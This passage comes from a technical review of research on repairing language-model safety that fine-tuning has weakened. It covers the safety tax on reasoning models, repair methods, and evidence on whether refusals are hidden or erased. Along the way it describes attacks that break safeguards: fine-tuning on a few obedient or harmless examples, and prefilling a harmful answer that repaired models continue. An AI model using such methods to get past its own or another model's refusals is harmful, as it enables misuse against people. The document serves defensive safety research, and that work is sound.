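A model may give fewer harmful answers simply because it no longer works. *Panacea* trained Llama 2 on maths problems, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data, and then added random noise to the weights. More noise meant fewer harmful answers, but it also reduced maths accuracy, which was 0.7% at the strongest setting. A model with accuracy that low is unlikely to be much help with harmful requests either.

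The method that *Panacea* proposes replaces the random change with a chosen one:

$$\varepsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}$$

where *h*(*w*) is the loss on harmful text for a model with weights *w*. The change *ε* points in the direction that makes harmful text less probable fastest, and *ρ* limits its size. The fine-tuning run is also modified, to find weights from which this final step will be effective. The developers report that harmful scores fell by up to 21.2%, with task accuracy 0.4% higher than after ordinary safety training. The direction of the change therefore matters a great deal. The method needs control over the fine-tuning run, so it can't repair a model that somebody else has already trained.

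Random noise would be a good control for other repairs. Testers could add noise of the same overall size as the repair, then measure safety and skill again. If the noisy model is as safe as the repaired one and has lost as much skill, the repair has probably done general damage.

### When preference training lowers general ability

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (April 2026), Zhang and colleagues made models unsafe on purpose, so there was no useful new skill to retain and the retention ratio doesn't apply. They checked for a loss of general ability instead, using the average score on four tests covering factual knowledge (MMLU), maths (GSM8K), reading comprehension (BoolQ) and everyday physical reasoning (PIQA).

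DPO, the preference-training method that generally restored safety best, also did the most harm to general ability, though Gemma 2 stayed fairly stable. The largest single loss reported, however, came from LoRA, when repairing one unsafe Llama model with 500 safety examples lowered its average score from 77.5 to 55.8. IA3, which trains far fewer parameters than LoRA, barely affected general ability but also did little to restore safety on that dataset.

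Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. Zhang and colleagues found this in a Llama model that they had made unsafe with LoRA. Its reading score fell from 85.2% to 66.1%, and 21.6% of its answers did not follow the required format. If the scorer marked all of those wrong, the model got 84.4% of the others right, so it could apparently still read as well as before. They attribute the loss after the LoRA repair to the same formatting problem but don't give a similar breakdown.

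Whether this counts as losing a skill depends on who uses the answers. A person would hardly notice a missing label, but a program that requires a fixed format would fail on one answer in five. Testers should report separate rates for badly formatted answers, wrong answers, and refusals of harmless task requests.

The maths scores may also be imprecise. Every GSM8K score in the published table of models before and after the attack is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test used only 64 questions. A score of 75% would then have a standard error of more than five points. A loss of 20 points in the overall average is far too large to be due to chance, but a change of one or two points may be.

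### The safety tax on reasoning models

The strongest evidence of a real loss of skill comes from models trained to reason step by step. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, for five passes on 1,000 safety examples of one of two kinds. DirectRefusal examples contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning and an immediate refusal. SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about the request. The table gives the average score on three hard tests, the retention ratio and the share of harmful answers to 1,000 requests.

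| Model | Reasoning score | Gain retained | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct (original) | 40.8% | – | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B (fine-tuned) | 63.4% | – | 60.4% |
| Repaired with DirectRefusal | 32.5% | −37% | 0.8% |
| Repaired with SafeChain | 56.3% | 69% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model very safe but worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain preserved over two thirds of the reasoning gain, but the model still gave almost twice as many harmful answers as the original model.

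The loss of skill varied between models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, DirectRefusal removed all of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's gain, while SafeChain preserved 93% of it. SafeChain preserved only 11% of the gain for LIMO, a third reasoning model, and did not reduce its harmful answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek lost little with SafeChain because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain reasoning, so the examples resembled what the model already produced.

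These results are consistent with the small losses in *Safety at One Shot*. Training on a thousand examples for five passes changes a model far more than ten updates on one example. The skills also differ. Learning to refuse has little to do with writing SQL, but DirectRefusal trains the model to think briefly and stop, which is the opposite of what reasoning training taught it. A small repair tested only on SQL might still cause a large loss of skill in a reasoning model.

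Later work has tried to reduce the tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that the methods available then helped but still left a slight loss. *ThinkSafe* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples, which fits the idea that familiar text does less damage, and reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several remedies, including freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning. It also cites evidence that shorter safety reasoning gives a better trade-off. But DirectRefusal's reasoning was short and did the most damage, so length can't be the only factor.

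The most ambitious reply is from November 2026. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax as the drop in reasoning score caused by safety training, or zero if there is no drop. They try to prevent it at each training step by comparing two gradients, *g*<sub>s</sub> for the safety loss and *g*<sub>r</sub> for the reasoning loss. If the safety update would make reasoning worse, they remove the part responsible:

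$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

The term in angle brackets measures how much the two gradients agree, and it is negative when they conflict. For example, if *g*<sub>r</sub> is (1, 0) and *g*<sub>s</sub> is (−0.6, 0.8), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 0.8). The correction removes the first component, which worked against reasoning, and keeps the rest of the safety update.

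Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. This is good evidence that safety training need not weaken reasoning. However, the method's mathematical guarantee holds only approximately, for small training steps, and only for the kinds of reasoning in the training data. The method also trains on maths, coding and other reasoning problems alongside the safety data, so it needs far more training than a method that uses only a handful of refusals, and some of the reasoning that appears preserved may have been retaught.

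### Harder tests of the skill

Running code tests it better than measuring its word overlap with a reference. Sun and colleagues run code during training and reward programs that produce the right output. Neither *Safety at One Shot* nor the TRACE study runs the SQL queries. Running them would catch wrong queries that pass a word-overlap check, and correct queries would pass even if their structure differed from the reference. The test database needs enough varied rows that a wrong query is unlikely to return the right answer by luck.

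Harder problems can reveal losses that easy ones miss. In *Safety Tax*, the model repaired with SafeChain retained 84% of its gain on MATH500, 61% on GPQA and 57% on AIME24, a mathematics competition. The AIME24 figure is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, and the model solved three fewer after the repair. Still, this order would be expected if damage to long reasoning shows up mainly on problems that need it.

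Unfamiliar problems test whether the model kept a general skill or only patterns that work on one dataset. The one-example and TRACE studies use SQL, maths and summary tests from the same collections as the training data. A stricter test of a maths tutor would use problems from another source, or add irrelevant facts to the usual problems. A stricter SQL test would use larger databases with unfamiliar column names. *Safety Tax* comes closer to a strict test, since its exams were not just held-out questions from the reasoning model's training set.

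A loss of skill that is too small to measure on short tasks could be serious on long ones. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 61% of such tasks, while one at 98% finishes 36%. A one-point difference on GSM8K would be within the usual margin of error. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the effect may be smaller. None of the repair studies discussed here reports a test on long tasks.

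They also don't directly test whether a repaired model can still learn useful new things as easily as before, which matters to any customer who plans another update. A simple test would be to train the fine-tuned and repaired models on the same new task, with the same settings, and compare their scores during training. It should also include a check of whether the models keep the first skill.

The five rounds of attack and repair in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* provide only weak evidence on this question. The attacks became slightly less effective from round to round, perhaps because the repairs left some lasting resistance to harm or because the model became harder to train on anything. Repeating the experiment with a harmless task in place of the attack would help distinguish these explanations.

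## What do these checks show about why safety was lost?

Fine-tuning seems to leave much of a model's knowledge about harmful requests in place, but an easy repair does not show that its original safety training survived. A few examples might teach the model to refuse all over again, or the repair might restore safety by undoing the new skill. The main studies arguing that safety remains but is hidden did not run the experiments that would best distinguish between these explanations.

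### The argument from easy repair

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that presented it as completely obedient, and its safety rate on AdvBench fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals then raised the rate to about 99%. Safety training typically uses more than 100,000 examples, so they find it implausible that ten examples erased its effect and ten more replaced it. They conclude that the model had kept its knowledge and had only stopped applying it.

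The strength of this argument depends on how often a few examples would also repair a model that had really lost its safety:

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden}\mid\text{easy repair})}{P(\text{erased}\mid\text{easy repair})}=\frac{P(\text{easy repair}\mid\text{hidden})}{P(\text{easy repair}\mid\text{erased})}\times\frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{erased})}$$

Suppose a few examples nearly always restore hidden safety. If they would restore erased safety only 5% of the time, an easy repair multiplies the odds that safety was hidden rather than erased by about 20. If they would restore erased safety 80% of the time, those odds rise by only a quarter.

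The argument also holds only if the repair brings in little from outside the fine-tuned model. Chhabra and colleagues copy the refusal direction from the original model into the fine-tuned one, so their repair could work even if fine-tuning had removed that direction completely. The same is true of repairs that copy back whole layers.

### Ten examples and a refusal opening

Guo and colleagues made a more detailed case for hidden safety in September 2026. Their Align-256 and Align-10k models, named for the amount of extra safety training they received, answered none of the HEx-PHI requests before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples broke the safety of both models. Ten safety examples repaired it, bringing the ASR back to 0% for both Llama and Qwen, though 50 were needed after longer fine-tuning.

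They also restored some safety without any training by starting each answer with a refusal such as "I'm sorry". They argue that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must already be in the model.

That is probably right, but the knowledge doesn't have to come from safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) had already tested refusal openings on base models, which had no safety training. The table compares the two studies.

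| Model | ASR: no opening | ASR: refusal opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4%, depending on the wording |
| Gemma 7B base | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1%, depending on the wording |
| Llama 3.1 Align-256, fine-tuned | 85.7% | 34.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Align-10k, fine-tuned | 59.6% | 2.1% |

In ordinary writing, people who begin by refusing rarely go on to help, and a model can learn this pattern without any safety training. The refusal opening therefore can't show whether safety was hidden or erased.

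The difference between the two fine-tuned models is more informative. Both were fine-tuned on the same 100 harmless examples and given the same opening, yet the opening removed 96% of the harmful answers from Align-10k and only 59% from Align-256. Some effect of Align-10k's additional safety training had apparently survived the fine-tuning.

### Reading and swapping internal activations

Guo and colleagues also looked inside Align-10k before and after fine-tuning. A language model passes an internal state through a series of layers, and each layer adds to it. The researchers used a method called the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into scores for the next token, as if the model stopped there. They then calculated a margin between refusal and compliance:

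$$m_\ell=\max_{t\in R}z_\ell(t)-\max_{t\in C}z_\ell(t)$$

Here *z*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*t*) is the score of token *t* after layer *ℓ*, and *R* and *C* are lists of tokens typical of refusal and compliance. Suppose refusal scores 10 and compliance 6 in the safe model, a margin of +4. If fine-tuning changed the scores to 3 and 6, the margin would be −3 because the refusal signal had mostly disappeared. If it changed them to 9 and 12, the margin would also be −3, but the refusal signal would remain and the compliance score would have risen above it.

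The result looked like the second case. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. This is only moderate evidence for the explanation that safety was hidden. Adding the same amount to every token's score does not change the output, so a high refusal score means little without a comparison to unrelated tokens. The researchers also did not report the same measurement on a model without safety training, whose refusal score might rise too.

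The logit lens only observes the model, so they next swapped activations between the two versions. They took the safe model's state after one layer, at the point where the answer is about to begin, and put it into the fine-tuned model. They measured the effect as

$$\text{Effect}(\ell)=\frac{m^{(\ell)}-m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m_{\text{safe}}-m_{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

where *m*<sup>(ℓ)</sup> is the final margin after the swap. An effect of 1 means that the swap restored the whole margin. Swapping the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of it, and the reverse swap turned the safe model's margin negative. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the lost refusals.

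This conclusion is too strong. After the final layer, the model only rescales the state and converts it into token scores. Replacing the state there copies almost the entire first-token prediction from the safe model, so the effect would be close to 1 wherever the damage was. Swaps at earlier layers had smaller effects, which is more informative. The fine-tuned model's later layers must have turned a safe state back towards compliance, so at least part of the change is in those layers.

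Guo and colleagues found separate support for this by estimating how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They interpret this as damage to the route from recognising harm to refusing. But the logit-lens and swapping experiments cover only the first token of the answer, and prefilling tests have shown that a repaired model can begin its own answers safely and still continue a harmful answer started for it.

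### What the utility tests covered

The study provides little evidence about whether the repair undid a new skill. Guo and colleagues used MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy (school science), which are general tests. None measures a skill that the Alpaca examples were supposed to teach, so nobody can calculate a retention ratio. Guo and colleagues reported scores from before and after the repair only for the 50-example version.

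Some of those scores were already too low to fall much further. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had cut the MMLU score of Llama Align-256 from 66.5% to 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the repair left it at 32.7%. The repair lowered the BoolQ scores of the Align-10k models, from 66.5% to 55.8% for Llama and from 78.6% to 65.5% for Qwen.

The results after LoRA fine-tuning are better evidence, because those models still had most of their general ability. No score fell by more than 0.7 points, but the paper has no over-refusal test. The skill scores in *Safety at One Shot* are stronger evidence that a small repair can restore refusals without reversing the fine-tuning.

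### Could a few examples teach refusal afresh?

Refusal may be easy to learn because models already learn much of it during pretraining. According to the blog post *Base LLMs refuse too*, base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. In two model families, chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that the base model already had. Results from the older LLaMA 1 were evidence to the contrary.

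A model labeled "base" may still have been influenced by safety training. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* notes that the base versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were not trained on unfiltered web text. Their training data may have included refusals written by other chatbots, which makes it hard to find a model that has never learned to refuse.

A small amount of safety data can also greatly reduce harmful behaviour, according to 2023 research cited in *Think Before Refusal* (2025). The paper's own training set of 2,000 examples includes 200 safety examples.

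Zheng and colleagues showed how to separate surviving knowledge from new learning. They trained a model from scratch on facts about 100,000 fictional people, such as their birthdays and employers, and taught it to answer questions about these people. When they then taught it about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

To test recovery, they retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and still reached 96% when the retraining started from the end of the second task. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must have kept those facts.

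Each fictional person has their own birthday, so a model can't pass that test by learning a single answer. The safety repair with ten refusals lacks this safeguard, because one polite refusal is an acceptable answer to every harmful request. A model that learned only that refusal would pass the refusal benchmark. Even in the experiment with fictional people, it was knowledge of the facts that survived, and the retraining could have taught the model from scratch to answer questions.

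A similar test for refusal could use an invented rule. During safety training, researchers would teach a model to refuse questions about a fictional substance that sounds harmless. They would then fine-tune the model until it broke the rule, and repair it with ordinary refusals that never mention the substance. If the model again refused questions about the substance but still answered questions about similar invented substances, part of its safety training must have survived, because neither pretraining nor the repair could have taught it the rule.

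### Switching off the new skill

The argument that a new skill suppresses safety comes from *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026), which presents the SafeReAct repair method. A different team developed TRACE. Li, Si and colleagues studied reasoning models and first tried changing the prompt. Showing two models examples of safe answers cut their harmful answers to AdvBench from 29% to 1% but lowered their maths scores by 11 points, which suggested that reasoning and safety compete.

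They then tried to disable the reasoning skill directly. They gave each weight *W* a score

$$S=|W|\cdot\lVert X\rVert_2$$

where ‖*X*‖₂ is the strength of the input that reaches the weight. A high score means that the weight matters for the data in question. They listed the top 40% of weights for reasoning problems, removed from the list any weight in the top 30% for a safety dataset, and set the remaining ones to zero. The paper calls these "neurons", although the score ranks individual weights.

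Harmful answers fell clearly after this pruning, but removing a random 20% of the neurons did not change safety. The researchers conclude that the reasoning skill had masked a safety mechanism that was still there.

The random pruning is not a close enough match to the targeted pruning to establish this. Only the targeted pruning protected weights that matter for safety. The two may also have removed different numbers of weights, since the targeted list could contain from 10% to 40% of them. Li and colleagues give no reasoning scores for the pruned models, so those models may have been too damaged to help with harmful requests. *Panacea*'s result with random noise shows that this can happen.

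SafeReAct trains a small LoRA adapter so that the full model's activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned model. On reasoning problems, it keeps the activations close to what they were before the repair. The table gives the results and the model each reasoning model was trained from.

| Reasoning model | Starting model | Harmful answers on JailbreakBench | Maths score (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
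| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, base | 33% → 0% | 88% → 87% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, base | 45% → 1% | 92% → 91% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B, base | 23% → 0% | 94% → 94% |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43% → 0% | 93% → 91% |

As a repair, SafeReAct did very well. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by at most two points. JailbreakBench is a slightly favourable test, because the researchers used it to choose the pruning settings and built the protected safety dataset from AdvBench. But harmful answers on XSTest also fell, from 8–27% to 2–5%. On a medical model, harmful answers fell from 66% to 6%, while the medical exam score fell from 77% to 74%. On a finance model, harmful answers fell from 47% to 3%, but the paper reports no test of the model's financial skill.

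The starting models are a problem for the explanation that the reasoning skill hid the original safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists base models as the starting point for the three R1 models in the table. These base models had not gone through the usual chat safety training, so there may have been no original safety to hide. The repair worked as well on the R1 models as on OpenThinker, which started from a safety-trained model. The R1 models may have learned some refusal from pretraining or from the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train them, but their easy repair is not evidence that earlier safety training had survived.

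### Does the skill suppress safety, or does any training disrupt it?

Guo et al. and Li et al. agree that safety is hidden but explain it differently. In the SafeReAct account, a strong new skill dominates the model's response to a harmful request. In the routing account, the link between recognising harm and refusing is so fragile that even ordinary training can break it.

The Alpaca experiments support general disruption as the explanation for the loss of safety. Everyday instructions teach a chat model hardly any new skill, yet training on 100 of them removed most of its refusals. When Guo and colleagues used two methods to select the 100 examples that should conflict least with safety, ASR still rose to between 53% and 71%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. The damage also extended beyond safety, with MMLU falling from 66.5% to 52.5% for Llama Align-256. With LoRA, MMLU did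 not fall and ASR reached only 24.5%.

General disruption does not fully explain the loss of safety. The same 100 examples lowered a science-trained Llama's accuracy on science questions from 90.9% to 77.4%, a much smaller drop than the one in refusals. Alpaca's answers nearly always comply with the request, so the data may train the model directly not to refuse, as well as disrupting it more generally. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless fine-tuning did only modest damage in its setting, so further training alone does not always cause a large loss of safety.

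*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for suppression in reasoning models. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's internal state. In several poorly protected models, including two of the R1 models that SafeReAct repaired, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply just before the answer. Cutting the reasoning short led to more refusals. Switching off about 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, reduced ASR to below 10%.

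The classifier may partly detect harmful topics rather than an inclination to refuse, because its refusal examples came from harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary chat. The experiments that changed the model are more convincing. They suggest that something active during reasoning works against refusal, but they don't suggest that the refusal came from earlier safety training.

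Each account may be right for different models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) warns that findings from ordinary chat models do not apply directly to reasoning models, because a reasoning model could decide to refuse at any point in its reasoning.

### What passing or failing each check implies

The checks from earlier sections can make hidden safety more or less plausible, but none of them can prove it.

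| Check | If the repaired model passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests and independent judges | The recovery is real, but all the explanations predict it | The repair may have fitted one benchmark or judge, so there may be no recovery to explain |
| Prefilling and unfamiliar prompts | More than the refusal opening came back, which favours hidden safety if the repair used only a few plain refusals | The repair mainly changed how answers begin, which a few examples could teach afresh |
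| Renewed harmful fine-tuning | If the model is as hard to break as the original, its original safety is probably working again | The repair may be a thin new habit, or traces of the harmful training may remain |
| Over-refusal | The model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, though it may have learned this in pretraining | The model may simply have learned to refuse more often |
| Retention of the new skill | The repair did not work by undoing the skill, and the skill and safety can coexist | Undoing the fine-tuning, or general damage, could explain the recovery |

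### Three control experiments

The most important control is to apply the same repair to a model that was never trained to refuse. This model should have the same pretraining and the same instruction training, with the refusals left out. If the fine-tuned model needs *n*<sub>repair</sub> examples to reach a chosen ASR and the control needs *n*<sub>new</sub>, the benefit of the earlier safety training is

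$$\text{saving}=1-\frac{n_{\text{repair}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$$

If the numbers are 10 and 200, the reduction is 95%, which would be strong evidence that something survived. If they are 10 and 12, the reduction is 17%, and refusal is simply easy to learn. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report this control. Qi and colleagues ran a partial version when they tried refusal openings on base models without any training. The R1 results are an accidental version, but they lack a matching safety-trained model for comparison.

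Another control is to fine-tune on data that teach the model nothing new, such as its own answers to harmless questions. Such data might barely change the weights, so researchers should keep training until the weights have changed as much as in ordinary fine-tuning. A similar loss of safety would suggest that changes of this size disrupt safety whatever the data teach. If the model stayed safe, that would suggest that the content of the new data matters more. The Alpaca experiments come close to this control, but Alpaca's answers differ in style from the model's own, so they still teach it something new.

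The last control compares models that have kept the same amount of the new skill. For SafeReAct's pruning experiment, researchers would protect the same safety weights and remove others at random until maths accuracy had fallen as far as it did after the targeted pruning. If the randomly pruned model became just as safe, general damage would explain the result. If it stayed unsafe, the case for suppression would be much stronger. A repair could be tested in the same way, by comparing it with another change to the weights that preserves an equal share of the new skill. Neither the routing study nor the SafeReAct study includes such a comparison.
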